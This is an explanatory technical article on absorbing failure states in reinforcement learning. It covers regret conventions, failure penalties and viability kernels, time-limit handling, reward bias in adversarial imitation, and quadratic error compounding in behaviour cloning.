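# Absorbing failure states in reinforcement learning

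## Sequential decisions, regret and absorbing states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents (programs, robots, controllers) that act step by step and try to collect as much reward as possible. An absorbing failure state is a situation, typically something like a drone being wrecked, that gives the agent the lowest possible reward and that no action can end. After most mistakes, an agent loses some reward but can still do better on the next step. If a mistake leads into an absorbing failure state, the agent also loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards, which changes what anyone can guarantee about a system that is still learning.

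*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes nearly the smallest problem with this feature. An agent starts in state s₁ and stays there, receiving a reward of 1 per step, as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves permanently to state s₂, where it receives 0 per step whatever it does.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | s₁ | 1 |
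| s₁ | b | s₂ | 0 |
| s₂ | a or b | s₂ | 0 |

By convention, the table assigns no reward to the step on which the agent takes b, which keeps the sums below simple.

### The Markov decision process

The two-state example has all four parts of the standard model, a Markov decision process (MDP): states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, and an action is one of the options open to the agent in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. They are all 0 or 1 in this example, but b could instead lead to s₂ with probability 0.3 and otherwise do no harm. A reward is the number the agent receives on a step, and in what follows it lies between 0 and 1.

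The Markov assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is less restrictive than it sounds because, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, one can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past still matters. For example, if a hard landing cracks a drone's frame, the state has to include the crack. An MDP also assumes that the agent sees the full state, which is more restrictive, since the drone's sensors may miss a hairline crack.

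A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. For example, a policy might always take action a, or it might choose between two actions by tossing a coin. An episode is one run of the process from a starting state, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it. The value of a policy in a given state at step t is the average total reward it earns from step t through step H.

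Values are easiest to compute backwards from the last step. With a horizon of 3, a policy that chooses between a and b by tossing a fair coin earns 1 half of the time in s₁ at step 3, so its value there is 1/2. At step 2, it earns 1 and stays in s₁ with probability 1/2, so its value is 1/2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3/4. At step 1, its value is 1/2 × (1 + 3/4) = 7/8, while "always a" has a value of 3. In s₂, every policy has a value of 0 at every step because the agent's choices there have no effect.

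Someone who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can find the best policy by this kind of calculation without taking any actions, which is called planning. Learning is needed when the agent lacks some of this knowledge and has to get it from experience or from somebody else.

### What makes a state absorbing

A state s is absorbing if every action taken in s leads back to s with probability 1, that is, if P(s | s, a) = 1 for all a. The definition applies outside machine learning too; *On the design and analysis of near-term quantum network protocols* (2022) uses the same one for quantum networks.

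A state is absorbing only if the agent stays in it under every action. An agent that follows "always a" never leaves s₁, but s₁ is not absorbing because b leads out of it. No action leads out of s₂, so the agent stays there under any policy.

Some authors apply the rule to a set of states instead of a single one. In *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the agent can move between states in the set, but every action in those states keeps it inside the set with probability 1. For example, a robot that has fallen down a stairwell can still move around at the bottom. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) treats the two formulations as equivalent because one can merge the set into a single state. If every state in the set gives a reward of 0, merging them loses no information about reward.

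A bad state that the agent can leave differs from an absorbing one. Suppose a delivery robot stalls, earns nothing, and needs five steps to start again. It loses about five steps of reward whether the horizon is 20 steps or 20,000. In s₂, the loss depends on how much of the episode was left. The distinction hardly matters, though, when the agent is unlikely to escape within the horizon. If an agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance per step of leaving a bad state, the state is not absorbing by the definition, but the agent has about a 90% chance of staying there for the next 100 steps.

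An absorbing state can be a success or a failure. Murphy, like many textbooks, uses the term for the state that ends an episode, which leads back to itself and gives a reward of 0. A solved maze fits that description as well as a wrecked drone does. Whether the state is a failure depends on the rewards, because the transition rule determines only that the agent stays there.

### Regret, from the start or from here

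Regret is the expected reward of a reference policy minus that of the learner. Kosoy uses the best possible policy as the reference. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a mentor, a person or policy that the learner can ask for an action while it is running. The mentor may be imperfect. Readers can usually spot which reference policy a paper uses, but they more easily overlook where that policy starts.

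Suppose the horizon is 100 and the agent takes a nine times, then b at step 10. It earns 9. The reference policy "always a", run from the start, earns 100, so the agent's regret is 91. Ninety of those 91 points come from steps when the agent is in s₂ and has no meaningful choice left. Regret can also be measured by comparing the agent with the reference policy started from the agent's current state. At step 11, the reference policy would be stuck in s₂ too and would earn no more than the agent. By this measure, the agent has zero regret for the remaining 90 steps, and its behaviour could even be called optimal.

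In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, He, Zhou and Gu (2020) define regret as the sum, over all steps t, of V\*(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ), where sₜ is the state the learner has actually reached, V\* is the value of the best policy from there, and Vₜ is the value of the learner's own policy from there. They note that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and, with no restart, stay stuck in them, so a guarantee of low regret does not ensure that it ends up with a good policy. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes the same point about asymptotic optimality, the requirement that an agent act optimally in the long run. Once an agent is in a trap (a state or set of states from which it can no longer reach good long-run reward), all its actions are equally bad, so all are optimal.

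Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, split a learner's total regret at a given step n into three parts. The first is the reward it has already missed. The second, state regret, is the future loss from being in a worse state than the best policy would have reached, even if the learner makes no further mistakes. The third, residual regret, is the loss from mistakes it makes after that step. Of the two ways of counting regret, comparing from the start includes all three parts, and comparing from step n includes only residual regret.

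In one example, a learner begins almost certain of a false hypothesis and therefore enters a state it can never leave, where one action gives a reward of 0 and the other 0.5. It learns the truth from its first reward there and takes the better action from then on, so its residual regret is exactly 0. But the best policy would have entered a different state and received 1 per step, so without discounting the learner's loss grows by 0.5 every step, forever.

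Adelman and colleagues prefer to track residual regret because it is the only part of regret a decision-maker can still influence. That is a fair reason when deciding whether to let an algorithm continue, but when deciding whether to deploy it at all, the losses they set aside as sunk are the ones that matter. Plaut and colleagues are concerned with crashes and surgical errors, so they run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, the first action leads permanently to either high or low reward. An agent that lands in Hell would appear successful if it were compared with the mentor only from the agent's own states. Compared with a mentor who reaches Heaven, it has a regret of T − 1 over T steps, which is close to the maximum.

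The choice between the two conventions matters much less when every state has a way back, because a bad position then leads to no more loss than the learner incurs in getting out of it. When failures are absorbing, the choice can determine whether a result has any bearing on safety.

### Episodes, single runs and discounting

How much future an agent stands to lose depends on how the problem treats time, and three arrangements are common.

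In the episodic setting, the agent acts over many episodes and is reset to a starting state after each. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a typical version with K episodes of H steps each, and defines regret as the expected loss from following the learner's policies instead of the optimal one. A failure therefore ruins only the rest of the episode in which it occurs. This setting suits video games and simulators, but it suits spacecraft only if a lost one can be replaced.

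Kosoy warns that "episode" means a real restart in some papers but only an interval of one long timeline in others. In the second case, regret compares the learner in each interval with a policy that shares the learner's past and acts optimally in that interval alone. If the agent entered a trap in an earlier interval, the comparison policy starts in the trap too, so the regret for the current interval does not include the loss from having entered it.

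The second arrangement is a single run, usually of T steps, with no resets, so later states depend on the agent's earlier actions. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) uses this setting and discusses two measures of regret. One evaluates the agent's policy at each step by the reward it would earn if it stayed fixed from then on, while the other lets the policy keep changing. Both start from the state the agent has reached, so neither records any further loss once the agent is in s₂.

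Discounting, the third arrangement, often goes together with a single run. It multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 on every step for ever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − γ). This quantity is the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Murphy gives the example of a controller that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95, which corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. (Definitions vary. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* counts the steps until only a fraction ε of the total weight remains, and with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 that makes 459.)

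Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Under this interpretation, discounting adds another absorbing state, with reward 0, which the agent enters by chance regardless of its actions. The reference policy faces the same risk, so the risk does not add to the learner's regret.

With γ = 0.99, a wrong action on the first step in s₁ lowers the value by 100. A wrong action 500 steps from now lowers today's value by only about 0.66, less than a single step's reward, even though the agent will be just as stuck. Under the definition of regret used by He and colleagues, an agent that takes b on its first step and then runs for a million steps has a regret of 100 on the first step and 0 on every later one, so its average regret per step is one ten-thousandth. Without discounting, and compared with the optimal policy from the start, its regret is a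 million.

Kosoy multiplies all discounted sums by 1 − γ, so values and regrets lie between 0 and 1 however long the effective horizon is. "Always a" then has a value of 1, and s₂ still has a value of 0. A regret of 0.5, which is harmless on the scale of He and colleagues, is therefore disastrous on Kosoy's.

### Learning from demonstrations and learning by trial

An agent can come by its policy in two quite different ways, and absorbing failures threaten them differently.

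In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert performing a task. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's actions from the states in recorded demonstrations. The learner needs no rewards and tries nothing out during training. Its regret is naturally measured relative to the expert. When the trained policy runs on its own, a small copying error may take it to states that the recordings don't cover. In Kosoy's problem, a competent expert's record consists of a in s₁, over and over. The record contains nothing about s₂, but that gap is harmless because no action helps there. The copy's performance depends on how often it picks b by mistake while still in s₁.

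In learning by trial, or exploration, the agent has no expert to copy. It acts, sees what happens and adjusts, and its regret is usually measured against the best possible policy. Its mistakes come from ignorance, and they count towards its regret because it makes them while learning. An agent that does not know which of the two actions is safe can find out by taking one, but if it picks the wrong one, it can no longer use what it has learned. A single recorded step from the expert would have been enough to identify the safe action. Without that record or some other source of knowledge, no algorithm can do well both in Kosoy's problem and in the same problem with the two actions swapped.

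## Writing a failure state into the model

In Kosoy's two-state problem, s₂ is permanent by definition, but in most models someone has to decide which situations count as failures and make them permanent. A drone simulator, for instance, may keep computing positions and speeds after the drone has flown into a wall, so a learner trained in it would find that hitting walls does little harm. The changes needed are small, but they determine which policy is best, and a careless change can make crashing the best policy.

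### Redirecting transitions

The construction has four steps:

1. Mark the unsafe states, or the unsafe pairs of a state and an action.
2. Add a new state, f, and redirect the marked transitions to it. For a marked state u, set P(f | u, a) = 1 for every action a. For a marked pair (s, a), set P(f | s, a) = 1 for that action only.
3. Make f absorbing by setting P(f | f, a) = 1 for every action a.
4. Choose the reward that the agent receives on each step in f.

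*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a shorter version without f. Each unsafe state leads back to itself and gives a reward of −C per step, whatever the agent does. Because all unsafe states give the same reward, merging them into a single f would change nothing.

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, marking a state as a failure can give a different risk from marking a state-action pair. Suppose a drone that flies low over trees hits a branch with probability 0.3. Marking the state "has hit a branch" keeps the risk of flying low at 0.3, while marking the pair "over trees, fly low" raises it to 1. The second model overstates the drone's risk, but this pessimism can be useful when nobody knows the true risk. For example, some safe-exploration algorithms treat poorly understood actions as leading to an artificial failure state, but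 only when planning.

Redirecting also removes everything the original model contained about what happens after a failure, including any chance of repair.

### Ending the episode

Most software has no state f and ends the episode when the drone crashes. This is equivalent to including f as long as f, like Murphy's end state, gives a reward of 0. For example, rewards of 1, 1 and 1 total 3 whether the episode then ends or continues with rewards of 0.

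Whether a reward of 0 makes a failure state bad for the agent depends on the other rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows this for a theoretical agent that knows its environment and maximises expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome and the agent avoids it. If they lie between −1 and 0, death is the best possible outcome, and the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

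Subtracting 1 from every reward is normally harmless. If all episodes last 100 steps, it lowers every policy's total by 100 and leaves their ranking as it was. But when a crash ends the episode, the steps after the crash escape the subtraction. For example, a designer might give a drone −1 per step to encourage quick deliveries. A drone that is 30 steps from its destination and one step from a wall then gets −30 for delivering its parcel and −1 for hitting the wall. The remedy is to give the failure state an explicit reward that is low enough, instead of leaving it at an implicit 0. (Some models of catastrophe need no failure state at all, because they multiply the payoffs of all steps together and a single zero wipes out the product.)

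### Points of no return

How low the failure state's reward must be depends on how long an agent can keep collecting reward once failure is unavoidable. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. The car is at a point of no return, where no policy can prevent the failure.

A simplified car makes it possible to find these states by hand. On each step, the driver lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. At speed 4 with six free cells ahead, braking on every step moves the car 3, 2, 1 and then 0 cells, so it stops just before the obstacle. With five free cells, the same braking makes the car hit the obstacle on the third step. Keeping or raising the speed would make it crash sooner.

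The general method works backwards from the failures:

- Mark every state in which all actions lead straight to a crash, such as speed 2 with no free cells.
- Then mark every state in which all actions lead to a crash or to a marked state. Speed 3 with two free cells is one, because braking leads to speed 2 with no free cells.
- Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. Speed 4 with five free cells joins on the third pass.

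The unmarked states, excluding the failures themselves, form the viability kernel. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the set of states from which at least one controller (the paper's term for a policy) can avoid failure forever. An agent has to stay in the kernel, because if it only avoids the failure states one step at a time, it may reach a state from which failure is unavoidable.

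Thomas and colleagues ask the engineer to list only the failures, because identifying the states from which failure is inevitable requires knowledge of the dynamics. For example, a crash is easy to recognise, but the distance at which it becomes inevitable depends on the brakes, the tyres and the road.

Papers define "safe" differently. Thomas and colleagues count points of no return as unsafe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls every state safe unless it is itself a failure. Under that definition, a car sliding down a slope towards a crash, with an engine too weak to climb back, is "safe but unviable".

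If every flight carries a small risk of a fatal gust, no state lets the drone avoid failure forever with certainty, so the viability kernel is empty. Eisele and colleagues therefore call a state viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per step, the drone's chance of failing is just under 1% within 100 steps and about 9.5% within 1,000. With δ = 0.01, its state is viable for T = 100 but not for T = 1,000.

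### How large a penalty is large enough

Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty for deterministic problems, in which each action has only one possible next state. Let ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and let the agent receive −C on every step after failure. The task continues forever, with discount factor γ. An action is fatal if it takes the agent out of the viability kernel. Suppose that failure follows within k steps of a fatal action, whatever the agent does in between.

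If the agent takes a safe action, it can stay in the kernel forever. At worst it receives r_min on every step, for a discounted return of r_min/(1 − γ).

If it takes a fatal action, the best it can hope for is r_max on k steps and −C from then on. This is worth

[r_max(1 − γᵏ) − Cγᵏ]/(1 − γ).

Every optimal policy avoids the fatal action if the second value is below the first. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

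r_max(1 − γᵏ) − Cγᵏ < r_min,

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᵏ − r_max.

Thomas and colleagues give the same condition but count the steps differently. They write H\* where the formula above has k, but they define H\* as the longest possible time from the point of no return to the failure. The agent reaches the point of no return one step after the fatal action, so k should be H\* + 1. In the car example, the driver might be at speed 4 with nine free cells and fail to brake. One step later the car is at speed 4 with five free cells, and it crashes at most three steps after that, so H\* is 3 and k is 4. Using H\* + 1 instead of H\* makes little difference to the threshold, which rises from 0.106 to 0.117 for H\* = 10, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99.

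However, the threshold depends heavily on k. The table uses the same rewards and discount factor. Its last column converts the penalty per step into a single penalty at the moment of failure, C/(1 − γ), which is 100 times as large.

| Latest failure after the fatal action (k) | Penalty per step must exceed | Equivalent single charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 10.6 |
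| 100 steps | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 151 | about 15,000 |

Late failures need larger penalties because discounting shrinks the penalty but not the reward the agent collects first. With k = 100, the steps before the failure account for 63% of the discounted weight and the steps after it account for 37%. A reward of 1 on each early step can therefore outweigh a penalty of up to 1.73 on each later step.

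The threshold is above 0 in every row, so ending the episode does not guarantee safety, even when no reward is negative. Suppose a cautious policy earns 0.3 per step forever, while a reckless one earns 1 per step for 100 steps and then wrecks the drone. If earning 1 per step forever is worth 1, the cautious policy is worth 0.30 and the reckless one 0.63, so the optimal policy wrecks the drone. A penalty of 0.92 per step would reverse the order here. The general condition requires a larger penalty because it allows for a safe policy that earns nothing.

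The derivation also relies on an endless future. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem called Last Moment, in which an agent can wait in state A for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. The agent cannot leave B, which gives −1 on every later step. If the episode lasts T steps, the best policy waits for T − 1 steps and jumps on the last, when no time remains for the penalty. An agent controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, behaved similarly when its input included the time remaining. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining distance from a leap that would have ended in a fall. Raising the penalty for falling would not help if the fall comes after the final step.

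### The threshold result for safe value functions

Massiani and colleagues ask more broadly whether a penalty large enough to make the agent safe also worsens its performance on the task. They apply a single penalty, p, on entry to the failure set, again assuming deterministic dynamics, and also a limit on the time between leaving the viability kernel and failing. They prove that there is a finite threshold p\* above which every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and achieves the highest return possible for a safe policy. Raising the penalty beyond this threshold does not reduce performance, since an optimal policy that starts in the kernel never incurs it.

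For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and failure within ten steps of the fatal action, their formula gives a threshold of 11.6, compared with 10.6 in the table. Their threshold is exactly 1 higher because they let the agent collect one more reward on the failing step.

Their example of a robot on a shelf shows how fast the threshold grows. The robot loses 1 per unit of time while it drives on the shelf, and nothing once it reaches the far end. If it drives over the ledge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, until it breaks on the floor. With their settings, a fall that lasts one unit of time requires a penalty of 4.4, and one that lasts five units requires 295. If the designer applied the penalty at the ledge and stopped the episode there, a penalty of about 1 would be enough. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure.

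The penalty needed also depends on where the ordinary rewards are placed. In a second example, a satellite has to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio contact. If the reward is 1 at the stable point and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, some satellites collect reward when they can no longer avoid failure, and the penalty has to reach 111.

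Eisele and colleagues avoid this conflict by training a separate safety policy on its own reward, which is 1 for every safe step and −1/(1 − γ) once on failure. Because every safe step earns the same reward, the agent gains nothing by taking risks and does best by postponing failure as long as it can.

These results concern optimal policies, which a learner does not have at the start. Without a model of the dynamics, it has to fail at least a few times before the penalty can influence it. Thomas and colleagues reduce the number of failures by letting the agent practise in a learned model, ten steps ahead. On four simulated robots, their algorithm matched or exceeded the rewards of several safe-learning methods that lack such a model, with a fraction of the failures, though it still failed sometimes. Larger penalties reduced failures further but slowed learning of the task, even though in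 theory a penalty above the threshold has no downside.

Random transitions cause a deeper problem. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action is unacceptable if it leads to failure with probability p or more even under the best later choices. They assume that every unacceptable action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their penalty formula divides by qγᴴ − p, which must be positive. But they also note that q cannot exceed p, so the divisor is always negative and no penalty satisfies the condition. This is to be expected if risks form a continuum, because a penalty large enough to rule out a 5.1% risk will usually rule out a 4.9% risk as well, unless the rewards happen to differ by the right amount.

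### Time limits are not failures

Training episodes usually have a time limit, often 1,000 steps, so that the agent practises from many starting points. In a task such as walking, the limit exists only for training, and the robot should be able to continue afterwards. Pardo and colleagues say that treating such a limit as a real termination is a common mistake.

The mistake arises from bootstrapping, which many algorithms use to learn values. They update their estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. After a real failure, the next state is absorbing with zero reward, so the algorithm correctly leaves out the second term. If the software uses the same signal for a timeout, the algorithm leaves out the term then too, and so treats a robot that was walking well as if it had entered a failure state.

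A robot that receives a reward of 1 per step forever has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If it cannot observe the clock and a timeout interrupts it on one step in 300, the estimated value settles near 75. A real fall still has a value of 0, so this error shrinks the estimated loss from falling by about a quarter.

The correction is to keep bootstrapping when a timeout ends the episode and to stop only at real terminations. With this change, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper in 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later reported significant improvements from the same correction, especially for the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more readily.

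Some time limits are part of the task, as in Last Moment. The episode truly ends at the limit, and the state has to include the time remaining. Otherwise the agent cannot tell the last step from the first, and its best policy in any episode longer than one step is never to jump.

### Implicit rewards in adversarial imitation

The implicit 0 can also mislead an agent that learns its rewards from an expert. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. It gives each state and action a score D between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that look more like the expert's. The learner's reward is based on this score.

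Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that common versions of adversarial imitation learning assign a reward to every ordinary step but give the absorbing state a reward of 0. Whatever the expert did, the learner then gains by prolonging the episode if the reward is the popular −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and by ending it if the reward is log D, which is never positive.

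In the paper's example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. The learner can instead go back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the first move before finishing. The discriminator gives the backward move a reward of about 0 because the expert never made it, but the learner collects the reward for the first move twice. The paper's rewards are about 0.30 for the first move and 0.48 for the last, with γ = 0.99. The expert's route therefore has a discounted return of 0.77 and the detour 1.06, so the learner earns more reward by imitating the expert less closely.

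The bias can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and scored everything 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's reward and outperformed behaviour cloning. A constant positive reward is enough to encourage the agent to stay upright, which is most of what it has to do in Hopper.

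They solve this by adding the absorbing state, marked with a flag, to the recorded episodes of both expert and learner, and letting the discriminator learn its reward as well. Reaching the absorbing state becomes attractive if the expert's episodes end at a goal, and unattractive if only the learner's episodes end early. On tasks with a simulated robot arm, the method learned from human demonstrations, while the version with −log(1 − D) and an implicit 0 failed completely, even with 600 of them. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes the practical drawback that the change turns a task with a finite horizon into an infinite one and requires extra code around each environment. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, propose changing the form of the reward instead.

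### Budgets and unsafe states that the agent can leave

A failure state with a large penalty expresses the requirement that the agent should never fail if it can avoid it. Many real requirements are weaker, such as "no more than one emergency stop per hundred trips". The usual model for these is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected total cost. If every visit to an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the limit caps the expected number of unsafe visits.

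A penalty cannot generally replace such a budget. Massiani and colleagues show this with a problem in which an agent either stays put for no reward or takes a rewarding action that leads to failure. The budget allows it to take the risky action with probability 0.1. Under a penalty p, the value of taking that action with probability θ is proportional to θ(1 − p/10). The best policy therefore always takes the action if p is below 10 and never takes it if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every θ is equally good, including the one that makes failure certain, so no penalty makes 0.1 the only best choice.

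Unsafe states can be absorbing or not under a budget, but the choice changes what the budget measures. If an unsafe visit ends the episode, the total cost is 0 or 1, and the expected cost is the probability of failure. If the agent can leave and return, the total cost is the number of unsafe visits, and an agent may offset several visits in one episode with none in others.

In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) rule out this kind of offsetting by limiting the average cost of each individual action. If the limit is 0.5, an agent that alternates between costs of 0 and 1 meets it on average but violates it by 0.5 on every second step, and they add up these violations. They find the safe states by working backwards, much as in the car example: a state is safe at a given step if some action respects the limit and leads only to states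 that are safe at the next step. But an agent that leaves the safe states continues to act and earn reward. The aim is to keep its total violation small over many episodes, which is reasonable for a failure like overloading a wireless network but would make little sense for wrecking a drone.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022) make absorption depend on accumulated costs. An observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, becomes more likely to stop the agent as its costs add up, so the agent can be stopped even if no single action is fatal. Once stopped, it receives 0 reward until the end of the episode. The state must include the accumulated cost, because the same manoeuvre is riskier after a series of bad ones.

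In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning using Entropy Regularizer*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026) no longer treat unsafe states as absorbing. Their earlier model ended the episode at unsafe states as well as at the goal, which simplified the computation. In the new model, only the goal ends the episode. The agent minimises its total cost until it reaches the goal, subject to a limit on the probability of entering an unsafe state before then. They argue that many safety violations are temporary, as when a robot strays into a forbidden area and corrects its course, or when a patient has a bad but reversible reaction to a treatment.

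The new model is more accurate for such cases, and it represents what the agent does after the violation. It also assumes that the agent eventually reaches the goal from every state, including unsafe ones, under any deterministic policy. That assumption excludes all traps, so a patient's death would still have to be modeled as a failure state.

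## How one mistake costs the rest of the horizon

In Kosoy's two-state problem, an expert who starts in s₁ and takes action a on all H steps earns a total reward of H. Suppose a copy of the expert also starts in s₁, but on each step there it has a small probability ε of taking b instead of a. If it first takes b at step t, it loses the reward for that step and every later one, a total of H − t + 1. Its regret relative to the expert therefore depends only on when it makes its first mistake.

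### Summing over the time of the first error

The copy makes its first mistake at step t if it takes a on t − 1 steps and then takes b. The probability of this is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. Multiplying by the loss and adding over all steps gives

regret = Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (H − t + 1), for t from 1 to H.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this sum as an informal explanation of why copying errors compound. The total is easier to find from the rewards. The copy earns the reward at step t only if it has made no mistake up to and including that step, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding these probabilities gives its expected reward, and subtracting that from H gives

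regret = H − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε.

For the fair coin used earlier, with ε = 1/2 and H = 3, the expected reward is 7/8 and the regret is 17/8. The sum over first errors gives the same regret, 3/2 + 1/2 + 1/8 = 17/8.

When εH is small, (1 − ε)ᵗ is close to 1 − εt, so the copy loses about εt at step t and about εH²/2 over the episode. Its regret can never exceed H, the most reward it could lose in an episode. The table uses ε = 0.001 and compares the absorbing failure with a mistake that loses only the reward for its own step.

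| Horizon (H) | Regret if a mistake costs one step (εH) | Regret with an absorbing failure | Approximation εH²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 50,000 |

Increasing the horizon from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the regret by 89, close to the factor of 100 expected from quadratic growth, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the regret by only 24. By step 10,000 the copy has almost certainly failed, having earned about 999 on average, and a longer episode just adds more steps in s₂. Regret therefore grows roughly quadratically only while the horizon is short compared with 1/ε.

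The outcomes behind these averages are very uneven. At H = 100, the copy finishes about 90% of its episodes without any loss and loses about 51 steps on average in the other 10%, so someone who watched five flights would probably see nothing wrong.

For regret to stay proportional to the horizon, the copy must be more accurate on longer tasks. To lose the same 5% of the expert's reward at H = 1,000 as at H = 100, it needs an error rate of about 0.0001 instead of 0.001. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows more generally that when mistakes are unrecoverable, an error rate of κ in a single state can cause a loss of order κH², so a learner may need an error rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/H. In Kosoy's problem, s₁ is such a state because the agent faces the same choice there on every step.

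### Why early mistakes matter most

So far, the error rate has been the same at every step. Bounds for behaviour cloning usually limit only the average error rate over the episode, calculated on the states the expert visits. If the average is 0.001 over 100 steps, the error probabilities of the steps add up to 0.1, but they can be distributed across them in any way.

If the copy has a 0.1 probability of erring at step 1 and never errs afterwards, its regret is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If it has the same probability of erring at step 100 and never errs before then, its regret is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Spreading the 0.1 evenly over the 100 steps gives the 4.9 in the table. The same average error rate can therefore produce regrets that differ by a factor of 100, the length of the horizon.

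In general, putting all of the error on the first step gives an error probability of εH and a loss of H, so the regret is the full εH², without the factor of 1/2. This requires εH to be at most 1, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

A copy can do this in Kosoy's problem only if its policy depends on the step number, because s₁ looks the same every time. In real tasks, the early states often differ from the later ones. For example, a drone takes off once per flight. If a copy mishandles one take-off in ten and flies perfectly otherwise, its average error rate over 100 steps is 0.001, and it loses a tenth of the expert's reward.

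Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a regret bound for imitation that grows quadratically with the horizon. They also gave an example that reaches it, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They count costs instead of rewards, and the copy's expected total cost in the example is

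(1 − εH) × (the expert's cost) + εH².

Concentrating the error at the start would produce this result. The copy would incur the maximum cost of H with probability εH and otherwise do as well as the expert.

No problem with rewards between 0 and 1 can be worse than this. Until its first mistake, the copy acts exactly like the expert, so it visits the expert's states and its error rate there applies. The probability that it makes any mistake is at most the sum of the step-by-step error probabilities, εH, and a mistake can cost at most H. Regret is therefore at most εH², or H if that is smaller. (Whether a cleverer learner could avoid such losses is a separate question, which lower bounds address.)

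### The performance difference lemma

The first-error sum is simple because nothing the agent does in s₂ matters. In most problems, an agent can make a mistake, recover and make another. The performance difference lemma accounts for all of these mistakes at once. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it.

In words, the learner's regret relative to the expert is the sum, over all steps, of what the learner's action at that step would cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Each cost is averaged over the states that the learner actually reaches. For episodes of H steps, *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) gives the lemma in a form equivalent to

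J(expert) − J(learner) = Σₜ E[Vₜ(sₜ) − Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ)], for t from 1 to H.

Here J is a policy's expected total reward, E is the average over the learner's episodes, and sₜ and aₜ are the learner's state and action at step t. Vₜ(s) is the expert's value in state s at step t, and Qₜ(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in that state and then letting the expert act.

Ross and colleagues' proof uses a series of hybrid policies. Each follows the learner for some number of steps, then switches to the expert. The hybrid that switches after 0 steps is the expert, and the one that switches after H steps is the learner. Neighbouring hybrids differ only in which policy acts at a single step, so the difference in their values is the value lost by using the learner's action at that step. These differences add up to the total regret.

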